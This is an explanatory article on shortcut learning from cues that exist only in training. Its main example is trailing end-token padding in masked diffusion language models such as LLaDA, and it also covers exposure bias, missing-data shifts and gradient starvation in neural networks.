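# Shortcut learning from cues that exist only in training, such as trailing padding

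## Training, padding and generation in sequence models

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model learns a rule that predicts the training targets well but fails under the conditions in which people use the model. Some shortcuts rely on training-only cues, which help during training but are missing or useless at inference, when the trained model runs on new inputs. One such cue is trailing padding, the filler tokens that training software adds after short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. The start of the padding marks the end of the real text, but this cue is absent when the model is about to generate a new answer.

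### Shortcuts

The problem is usually nicknamed Clever Hans, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s as able to do arithmetic and tap out the results with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes repeating the questions with large blinders on the horse. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only two out of 35 when he could only hear the questioner. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, which questioners did without knowing it as the taps reached the correct number.

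Hans had answered much more accurately in earlier tests with smaller blinders. In 39 of those 108 trials, nobody could be sure whether he had peered over the edge, and 72% of his answers in these uncertain trials were correct. Von Osten counted such trials as blind ones, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs. If a test removes a cue only partly, a learner that depends on the cue can still pass.

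Image classifiers also learn such shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier with excellent test scores on a public photo collection. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and the classifier relied mainly on that tag. Removing the tag considerably lowered the score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". The test scores didn't expose the problem because the test photos came from the same collection. A second network in the study recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the image border. Engineers had added the padding only to make the images square, as the network required, but it was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes.

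*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a simple fully connected network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left. Shape and location separate the two classes equally well in the training data, and the network used location. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. A model's design therefore limits which cues it can exploit, and in text models the relevant part of the design is attention.

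### Models that write from left to right

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token at a time from left to right. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $r$ of $L$ tokens, the model defines

$$p_\theta(r \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}),$$

where $r_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $i$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Each factor is a next-token prediction.

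The tokens in $r_{<i}$ come from different sources in training and inference, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that much of the debate about these models conflates the two. In training, which uses teacher forcing, the model receives the true earlier tokens of the answer and learns to give high probability to the true next one. If the reference answer is "It is Paris", the model is trained to predict "Paris" after "It is", even if it would have begun with "The city". At inference there is no reference answer, so the model uses the tokens it has already generated.

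*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls this mismatch by its established name, exposure bias. Its best-known consequence is that errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer is entirely correct with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider error accumulation the shallower problem, because a program that checks and backtracks could still get good answers from an accurate next-token predictor. They worry more that the answer tokens revealed during training can prevent the model from becoming accurate in the first place.

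Attention lets each position in a transformer, the standard network design for language models, use information from other positions. Left-to-right models use causal attention, which limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. This makes teacher forcing practical. The network receives the whole reference answer at once and makes every next-token prediction in a single pass, each without access to the token being predicted. Bidirectional attention lets every position use information from every other position.

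### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model uses bidirectional attention and learns to fill in blanks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an influential one, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. When they fine-tuned it on pairs of prompts and answers, each training step went as follows:

1. Draw a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each answer token by a special mask token with probability $t$, independently of the others. Leave the prompt as it is.
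3. Have the model predict the original token at every masked position, all in one pass.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[\tilde r_i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, \tilde r)\right].$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the partly masked answer, $\mathrm{M}$ is the mask token, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so only masked tokens count. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over training examples, masking rates and random maskings. The factor $1/t$ compensates for the varying number of masked tokens: at $t = 0.1$, only about a tenth of the answer is masked, and each prediction is weighted by 10.

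Because the masking rate varies over the whole range, the model trains on everything from answers with a single missing word to answers that are entirely blank. Generation starts with a blank answer. The user picks a length, and the decoder (the procedure that turns predictions into text) places a canvas of that many mask tokens after the prompt. The model predicts every position in one pass. The decoder keeps the predictions with the highest probability, leaves the rest masked, and runs the model again with the kept tokens as part of the input. In one set of LLaDA experiments, the canvas had 512 positions and the decoder took 256 steps, or two tokens per step.

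Decoders differ in how they choose which positions to commit. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists three common ways to rank them: by the probability of the top candidate, by its lead over the runner-up, or by the entropy of the whole prediction, which measures how spread out it is. According to *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026), open-weight models now mostly commit every position whose confidence passes a threshold (0.9 in the paper's tests), or the single most confident position if none passes. These decoders never revise a commit, so a wrong token placed early stays in the context of every later prediction.

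Many systems also restrict the order in which they fill in tokens. Block decoding divides the canvas into consecutive blocks and completes each block before starting the next, but it can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. In LLaDA, this changes only the fill-in order, and the model can still attend to later blocks, which contain only mask tokens. Some newer models build the blocks into the network, with bidirectional attention within each block and causal attention between blocks.

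The restriction greatly affects LLaDA's accuracy. Nie and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model scored 73.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when it decoded in blocks of 32 tokens, but 12.9% when the decoder could commit its most confident predictions anywhere on the canvas. Accuracy fell because the model filled most of the canvas with end tokens and cut the answer short, a failure called end-token overflow.

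### A padded batch

The end token, which most papers write as EOS for "end of sequence", marks the end of a text. It is part of the answer because a model has to learn when to stop. Padding is filler added to short examples, because hardware trains on many examples at once and handles them most easily as a rectangular table. Below are three answers, with each word treated as one token and without their prompts, which are all the same length.

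| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | end | pad | pad | pad | pad |
| What is the capital of France? | It | is | Paris | end | pad | pad |
| How do birds fly? | By | flapping | their | two | wings | end |

Six of the eighteen cells are padding. They do no harm in a left-to-right model, for two reasons. First, *VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that causal attention prevents earlier positions from attending to them. Second, the training objective skips them, so the model never learns to produce them. At inference, the program stops once the model writes the end token, so the remaining cells never need to be filled.

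A diffusion language model generates text in a sequence of fixed length, so it has to fill the positions that the answer doesn't need. LLaDA's training pads these positions with extra copies of the end token and treats them as part of the answer, masking them like any other token and counting them in the loss. Nie and colleagues call this crucial because it teaches the model to control the length of its answers.

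| | It | is | Paris | end | pad | pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right: readable when predicting "Paris" | yes | yes | target | no | no | no |
| Left-to-right: enters the loss | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Diffusion: readable when predicting "Paris" | unless masked | unless masked | target | unless masked | unless masked | unless masked |
| Diffusion: enters the loss | if masked | if masked | if masked | if masked | if masked | if masked |

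The word "masking" covers three different things here, and two of them have opposite effects on the loss.

An attention mask controls which positions a model can attend to. The causal mask is one example. Another is the row of ones and zeros that common software uses for each sequence in a padded batch, where zeros mark the positions to ignore. In the example in Hugging Face's *Glossary*, a sentence of 8 tokens is padded to match one of 19, so its mask has eight ones and eleven zeros.

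A loss mask controls which tokens count toward the loss. In the programming library PyTorch, engineers usually apply it by replacing the correct answer with −100, which the loss function skips by default, as a reply in the forum thread *Does the transformers Trainer.train() automatically set positional attention masks?* explains. Leaving a token out of the loss does not hide it from the model's attention, or vice versa. For instance, the model can often read a prompt that is left out of the loss.

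The mask token of a diffusion model is an input symbol that stands in for a hidden word. Positions that hold a mask token count toward the loss, whereas positions under a loss mask do not. Other positions can also attend to a mask token, which shows that a blank is there but not what belongs in it. The length of the sequence is therefore visible even when every position is masked.

Suppose a training step on the second row uses a masking rate of 0.5 and hides positions 2, 3 and 5. The model's input is then "It", two blanks, an end token, a blank and an end token. The end token at position 4 shows that exactly two words are missing, and the blank at position 5 is easy to predict because it lies between two end tokens. If the model gives probability 0.5 to "is", 0.2 to "Paris" and 0.99 to the hidden end token, the row contributes 2 × (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.01), or about 4.6, to the loss, nearly all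 of it from the two words. When the model answers a user, every position starts blank, and no end token marks where the answer stops until the decoder commits one that the model has predicted.

Developers noticed early that the amount of padding matters. *LLaDA-MoE* (2025) describes a later model in the LLaDA family with a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Its developers limited fine-tuning examples to about 4,000 tokens because most were shorter than that, and they feared that padding everything to 8,000 would make the model produce too many end tokens.

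A diffusion model can also do without padding. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, on one continuous stream of examples, each with a single end token. They cut the stream into sequences of 8,192 tokens and masked prompts as well as answers. To generate text, they append one block of mask tokens at a time and stop once a finished block contains an end token. In this kind of training, a visible end token can still show where a partly masked answer stops, but no long run of copies follows it.

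## What counts as a cue that exists only in training

Trailing padding is one of many cues that a model has in training and lacks later. To define them, let $y$ be the target that the model learns to predict, $x$ the content that users will also supply, and $c$ a cue that comes with the training data. Training fits the conditional probability

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x, c).$$

At inference the model still has a slot for the cue, but something else, $\tilde c$, fills it. The cue is training-only if two conditions hold:

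1. In training, $c$ improves the prediction of $y$ even for a model that already has $x$.
2. At inference, $\tilde c$ adds no information about $y$ to what $x$ already provides.

In the padded answer "It is Paris", $y$ might be the hidden word "Paris", $x$ the question, and $c$ the end tokens after the answer. Whether a cue exists only in training depends on how people run the model. For example, if a program asked users for the exact number of words they wanted and placed an end token after that many words before generation, the end token would be an ordinary input.

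### Four ways to lose a cue

The cue may be missing when the model is deployed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of drugs that treat it. An undiagnosed patient has no such entry. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) warns that developers can create this problem while trying to avoid gaps in their data, especially if they include measurements that will be unavailable once the model is in use.

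A cue may also exist only in training because the place where it appeared holds a constant during generation. In training, a masked diffusion model's input has end tokens in different places for different answers. When the model starts to generate, every answer position holds the same mask token, whatever the question.

In other systems, the software suppresses the cue. Liu and colleagues pad their training answers with a separate filler token instead of extra end tokens. At inference, they set the filler's score to minus infinity so the decoder can never choose it. The filler that appeared next to the blanks in training is therefore never on the canvas at inference.

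Finally, the model may have to generate the cue itself at inference. A model that learns addition by teacher forcing sees the correct first digit of the sum when it predicts the second. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that this may reveal part of the answer, because the last digit tends to be small when two one-digit numbers add up to ten or more. It is 0 in nine of the 45 such sums and never 9. At inference, the model must produce the first digit itself. That digit depends only on the question and on chance, so it contains no new information about the correct sum.

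This last case arises only when the right answer is fixed. In free text, a model that has begun with "The city" can continue from there, and it loses little by not having the reference answer's opening, "It is".

### A coin and two clues

A small calculation shows how much a model's accuracy can fall when a cue is lost. Let $y$ be the result of a fair coin toss. The content $x$ matches $y$ 80% of the time, the cue $c$ matches $y$ 99% of the time, and $x$ and $c$ are independent given $y$.

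Because of this independence, a model can add up the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The content contributes $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ and the cue $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60$, with a plus sign for heads and a minus sign for tails. When they disagree, the cue outweighs the content by 3.21, which means the cue is right with a probability of 96%. The best possible predictor therefore always gives the same answer as $c$. It is right 99% of the time, both in training and on any held-out data that include the cue.

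*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature in regression can improve the test loss as long as the test data come from the training distribution.

Problems arise when something else fills the slot. The table shows how the optimal predictor performs in four situations. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct side, so a model that always answered "50:50" would have a loss of 0.69.

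| What the cue's slot holds | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The true cue | 99% | 0.05 |
| Nothing, and the model falls back on $x$ | 80% | 0.50 |
| "Heads" every time | 50% | 1.90 |
| The model's own guess, based on $x$ | 80% | 1.20 |

With the slot stuck at "heads", the model always answers heads and is right half the time, although using $x$ alone would give 80% accuracy. Its loss is nearly three times that of the 50:50 model because it is always at least 96% confident. In the last row, the model predicts the cue from $x$ and then uses that prediction as additional evidence. It is no more accurate than before, but its confidence rises to 99.7%.

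How the data encode a missing cue can determine whether losing the cue leads to the second row or the third. If the data use +1 for heads, −1 for tails and 0 for a missing cue, a missing cue adds nothing to the log-odds, and $x$ determines the prediction. If the data instead use 1 for heads and 0 for both tails and missing, the model treats every missing cue as tails.

In hospital records, a missing entry can look the same as a true negative. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) examines the records of 121,329 adults whom a regional healthcare provider had tested for COVID-19. The records listed 40.5% of them as vaccinated, but according to official data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the others had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, and their records looked the same as those of unvaccinated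 people.

A marker for missing values helps a good deal. Zhou and colleagues prove that if values go missing at random, or for reasons visible in the complete part of the data, then the marker makes the best prediction for any given input the same in training and in use. However, the model can learn that prediction only from training data that include inputs with the marker. If every training example contains the cue, a neural network is never trained on inputs without it. The additive coin model can handle a zero because its form is simple, but a network may not. Cue dropout removes the cue at random from training inputs, so the network also trains on inputs without it.

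The damage from an unmarked gap has no upper limit. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, here with numbers filled in, the cue $c$ and two noise terms each have variance 1, and

$$x = -10c + \text{noise}, \qquad y = 10c + x + \text{noise}.$$

The best predictor is $10c + x$. Because $x$ consists mostly of $-10c$, the two large terms cancel. Replacing $c$ with zero makes the model predict $x$ alone, which gives a mean squared error of 101, compared with 2 for a model that always predicts the average. Larger coefficients can make this gap arbitrarily large.

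### Two kinds of harm

In the coin example, the model has learned how $x$ relates to $y$, and its only flaw is that it relies on a cue that is no longer present. Someone who notices this can restore accuracy to 80% without retraining by removing the cue's contribution from the sum.

A worse outcome is that the model never learns to predict $y$ from $x$. Without the cue, learning to use $x$ would lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.50. With the cue, it lowers the loss only from 0.056 to 0.048, less than a twentieth of that gain, and accuracy stays at 99%. If training stops before the model makes this small improvement, it will do no better than chance once the cue is removed. A change at inference won't fix this, so the model will need new training.

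Bachmann and Nagarajan describe both harms under teacher forcing. The revealed answer tokens let the model fit later tokens by a trivial rule. The model then learns nothing about the full solution from those later tokens, which makes the first token harder, and sometimes practically impossible, to learn.

### Failures that look similar

"Shortcut" usually suggests an ordinary spurious correlation, whose cue is still there when people use the model. The 2024 survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that does not really predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow at the beach. They also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had largely learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan,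 and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the model would do well after training if it had the true cue. The blood-pressure model would do well again if the new patient's record listed the drugs. The cow classifier already has the photo's true background, and it fails because that background no longer goes with the same label as in training.

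*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) sets out the statistical terms for these changes. Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the probability of $y$ given the input, and concept shift does the reverse. A clearly marked gap is a covariate shift. A stuck slot is harder to classify. "Heads" in the slot meant heads 99% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in use, which resembles concept shift. But nothing about coins has changed, and the model would fail even on the tosses it trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same distinction between the shortcuts that earlier work found in transformers, which fail on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and the ones they describe, which fail on new problems of exactly the kind in the training data.

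Exposure bias is easy to confuse with the self-generated case, because both arise when a model has to continue its own text. Researchers disagree about how much the resulting errors accumulate. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested this by giving a language model long openings made of real text, its own text, shuffled words or random words. If errors accumulated, the shuffled or random openings should have led to badly distorted continuations. After comparing samples by eye, the researchers doubted that errors accumulate.

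Later studies that measured the effect found evidence of exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) counts the errors a model makes beyond those expected at a steady rate per token, and concludes that errors do accumulate. *MemDLM* (2026) extends the question to masked diffusion models by comparing the loss on a model's own half-finished answers with the loss on correct answers at the same masking rate. The ratio rises steeply towards the end of generation. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports the problem in a small model that learned to reason from text written by larger models.

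A model that depends on a training-only cue, however, can fail at the first token, before it has made any other error. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, using a path-finding task, that either fault can occur without the other. The remedies differ too. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that replaces about a fifth of the correct tokens in the training context with the model's own, which gets the model used to its mistakes. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, mixing in the model's own output does not help a model that has failed to learn the next step.

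Leakage is a broader idea, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". When information leaks between the training and test sets, for instance because the same record is in both, the test score overstates how accurate the model will be in deployment, even though the model gets the same kinds of input there as in training. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four, the same four that reported better results from complex models than from logistic regression, a much older method. When they corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage almost disappeared.

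A training-only cue damages the model itself, and a test under realistic conditions would reveal the damage. The same cue can also be leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan list the blood-pressure drugs as leakage because test records that contain them inflate the score, and the drugs are also missing from the model's input for a new patient.

Overfitting is also a different problem. Geirhos and colleagues use the term for rules that work on the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source. More data usually reduces overfitting, but it would not help in the coin example, where 80% and 99% are the true rates, not estimates from a small sample. Bachmann and Nagarajan likewise point out that a model could fit an infinite amount of data using the shortcut they describe.

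Attackers can also plant a trigger, such as a rare phrase that they pair with a chosen answer throughout the training data. The model then behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. A training-only cue instead does harm when it is missing, and it can arise without anyone planning it.

### Is the length of an answer spurious?

Padding is a hard case for the definition because the information it reveals is true. "It is Paris" does have three words, and an answer with room for thirty words would be worded differently.

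The usual statistical test, whether a correlation is causal, does not settle what counts as a cue that exists only in training. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm. A non-causal correlation can still be useful. For example, the brightness of the night helps predict the tides because both depend on the phase of the moon.

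*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from those that are necessary but not sufficient. The name "Spielberg" in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing it doesn't change whether the review is positive. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that ignored it would misread many sentences, and so would one that looked at nothing else. When Joshi and colleagues removed necessary features from a model's internal representations, its performance dropped significantly.

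The place where trailing padding starts is a necessary feature because it limits which answers fit. If an end token follows two blanks after "It", then "is Paris" fits and "is the city of Paris" does not. The amount of padding is irrelevant, at least in the scheme that Liu and colleagues describe, where software pads every example to the length of the longest one in its batch. The amount then depends on which other examples happen to be in the batch. With prompts of equal length, "It is Paris" gets two padding tokens in a batch whose longest answer has six tokens, and 40 in a batch whose longest answer has 44.

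The link between an answer's length and its wording is therefore sound. The problem is where the length comes from. If $r$ is the answer and $\ell$ its length, then

$$P(r, \ell \mid x) = P(\ell \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, \ell).$$

When the model can see where the padding starts, a training step teaches it only $P(r \mid x, \ell)$, or how to choose words for a known length. At inference, the model must also determine the length, which the padding supplied as an input during training. The training-only cue is therefore the true length revealed by the padding. The model can still legitimately use any length it estimates from the question.

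Models do learn something about answer length from padding. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaDA model with end-token padding, gave it prompts with fully masked answers, and recorded the probability of an end token at each position. That probability closely matched the share of training answers that had ended before that position. They use the equivalent signal from their filler token to choose the canvas size. Before generation, their program checks whether the probability of filler is clearly high at the last 16 positions. If it isn't, the program adds 32 positions and checks again.

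A model that made the same forecast for every question could also produce this match. The match therefore shows that the model has learned how long answers tend to be, but not that it can judge how long a particular answer should be.

Even a good forecast causes problems if the decoder commits an end token too early, because the model then relies on that token as much as it relied on the true ones in training. Similarly, the coin model in the last row of the table guesses correctly 80% of the time but gives its guess the weight of a cue that was right 99% of the time.

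## Why gradient descent relies on such a cue

In the coin example, even the best possible predictor follows the cue, because the cue is right more often than the content. But neural networks also rely on cues that are no more accurate than the content, and sometimes less accurate, because of how gradient descent trains them. It changes every weight a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss, and the size of each change depends on how wrong the model still is. Once a cue has removed most of the error, gradient descent does little to make the model learn anything else.

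### How a cue uses up the error

A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the content $x = y$ and the cue $c = 3y$ both reveal it perfectly, with the cue as the larger signal. Logistic regression combines the inputs into a score, $s = wx + vc$, and gives the correct label the probability $1/(1+e^{-ys})$. Call 1 minus that probability the remaining error, $\epsilon$. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

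$$\Delta w = \eta\,\epsilon\,yx = \eta\,\epsilon, \qquad \Delta v = \eta\,\epsilon\,yc = 3\,\eta\,\epsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The table follows two models that start with zero weights and train with $\eta = 0.1$, one without the cue and one with it.

| Steps taken | No cue: error | No cue: content weight | Cue: error | Cue: content weight | Cue: cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
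| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 49% | 0.05 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.10 | 29% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 46% | 0.15 | 24% | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.18 | 1.0% | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.57 | 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.07 |

The first training step raises the content weight equally in both models. After that, in the model with the cue, the cue shrinks the error so fast that the content weight barely moves. If the cue's slot holds zero at inference, this model still picks the right label after 1,000 training steps, but it gives that label a probability of only 67%, compared with 99% for the model that never had the cue. If the slot is stuck at 3, it adds about 6.2 to every score, and the model always answers +1.

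This model gives the content too little weight, but the weight has the correct sign. The outcome is worse if a network must first build the content feature from raw input. To imitate this, suppose the content passes through two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0.01, so that it contributes $abx$ to the score. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. The next table shows how long the content's contribution takes to reach a size of 1, which on its own would give the correct label a probability of 73%.

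| Training data | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| No cue | about 100 |
| Cue wrong in 1 example out of 100 | about 2,100 |
| Cue always right | more than 10¹⁸ |

Without the cue, the error stays near one half and both content weights grow by about 5% per step. If the cue is always right, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The weights then grow only as the ninth root of that number, so growing a hundredfold takes about $100^9$ steps. If the cue is occasionally wrong, the model makes confident mistakes on the exceptions. The average error then levels off at about 2%, which keeps the content weights growing, so in this calculation a few exceptions determine whether the model learns the content.

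### What makes one feature win

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they found that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) give a more general definition in *Gradient Starvation*, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, this happens when two features differ in strength and their learning is linked. On this account, training for longer should not help much, but keeping the error from vanishing should.

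Pezeshki and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that classified every digit correctly would have scored 75%. The digits were also red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training set and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test. They then added a penalty on large scores, which stops the colour alone from producing scores so large that the error disappears. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes. This supports the account, although they chose the penalty's strength with access to the test conditions.

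Their discussion also includes a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to find arrows, so training doesn't push it to learn chess. The arrows are always right in training, but new games have none. Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the strong ones still work at inference.

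In the digit experiment, colour predicted the label better than shape did during training, so any good learner would have used it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models rely on a cue that is sometimes wrong even when the content alone always predicts the label correctly. They found two causes, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

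Statistical skew comes from how often the cue is right. Suppose both inputs have size 1 and the cue agrees with the label with probability $p$. The first training step moves the content weight in proportion to 1 and the cue weight in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0.9 for a cue that is right 95% of the time. Later steps could undo the model's reliance on the cue, since the content is sufficient to predict the label, but by then the errors are small and so are the updates. The ratio of the cue weight to the content weight shrinks only as 1 over the logarithm of training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

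To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched its class and one with a cue that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every non-matching copy. Networks trained on this set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, even though the duplicates contained nothing new.

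Geometric skew would remain even if training went on forever. On data that a straight boundary can separate, logistic regression gradually approaches the smallest weights that keep every example a fixed distance from the boundary. Fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases. The weights can therefore stay smaller if the model uses the cue for the majority and the content only for the exceptions. If $q$ is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the examples, the cue's weight is at least $1 - 2\sqrt{q}$. At $q = 0.01$, that is 0.8. Reversing the cue then reduces a margin of 1 by 1.6, which puts the closest examples on the wrong side. As the exceptions disappear, $q$ falls towards zero and reliance on the cue grows. The argument covers linear models, but Nagarajan and colleagues saw a similar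 failure in a deep image classifier. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points or more when the colour of a line added to each photo stopped matching the class.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) make the stronger prediction that networks may use only the simplest feature and ignore all others, even more accurate ones. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. In one dataset, each example had 50 inputs. A single cut-off on one input separated the two classes, but that input was uninformative in 10% of the examples, so a network using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. Any of the other 49 inputs was enough to classify every example correctly, but the classes alternated in seven bands along each one, so separating them took six cut-offs.

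The networks scored about 95% on new examples, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance, when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple input among the examples. An extensive search over training settings did not improve the networks' results. Yet the same kinds of network reached 100% when trained on the 49 complex inputs alone.

The two-weight calculation predicts a better result, because the uninformative examples should have kept the error from vanishing. But these networks fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, well above what the simple input allows. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, which removes the error as effectively as learning the bands.

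Such results depend heavily on how the researchers build their data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because they had no general definition of a feature. The paper provides a definition and establishes simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity is one of several properties that make a feature easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). They generated data with two hidden features and controlled both properties. One way they made a feature more available was to amplify it, as the logistic example amplifies its cue by 3. When the two features were equally predictive,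 networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. In one such setting, the shortcut indicated the correct label 85% of the time and the other feature 90%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large.

Linear models showed little of this bias, which limits how far the logistic example generalizes. When neither input is always right, logistic regression has one best set of weights, and making an input 64 times as large makes its best weight 1/64 as large. Amplification then affects only the speed of learning. In the logistic example, both inputs were always right, so there was no best set of weights and the larger input kept more influence over the prediction. Hermann and colleagues found that a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce the bias, and that more layers made it worse.

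They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of composite images of waterbirds and landbirds in front of water or land. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Removing the background's colour or reducing its share of the image made the networks more accurate on birds in front of the "wrong" background.

### Ignored, or never learned?

All these experiments measure what a network relies on when it answers. But Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network can rely on a cue and still have learned the content. A classifier's last layer is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. If that layer gives the background a large weight and the bird a small one, the network will seem unable to recognise birds even though it can.

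A network trained on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird was right only 38.4% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the same network was shown the same birds on plain grey, its accuracy for the harder of the two kinds of bird was 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well as it would have without the background cue, even though none of its training images had a mismatched background.

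This network, however, had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photos. In the two-weight calculation, pretraining is like starting the weights near 1 instead of at 0.01, and the cue can't stop a feature from forming if pretraining has already produced it.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which represented the content, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. Shah and colleagues had earlier used the version with vehicles and found that networks relied only on the digit, although one network could sort the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue.

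When the top half always matched the label in training, all the networks relied on it completely and got 0% right on images whose halves disagreed. Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the earlier layers unchanged and fitted a new last layer to balanced data, where the top half no longer predicted the label. This gave high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. In the first two sets, then, the earlier layers had already learned to represent the content. When the top half matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training images, the new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three sets.

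The objection therefore holds when the cue has exceptions, when the content is not much harder to learn than the cue, or when pretraining has already taught the model the content feature. A cue is most likely to prevent learning when none of these is true and the cue is present from the start of training. Some training-only cues are, by construction, always right and much easier to use than the content. The chess arrow is one, and the true earlier tokens of an answer can be another, as in the tasks where Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models never learned the solution.

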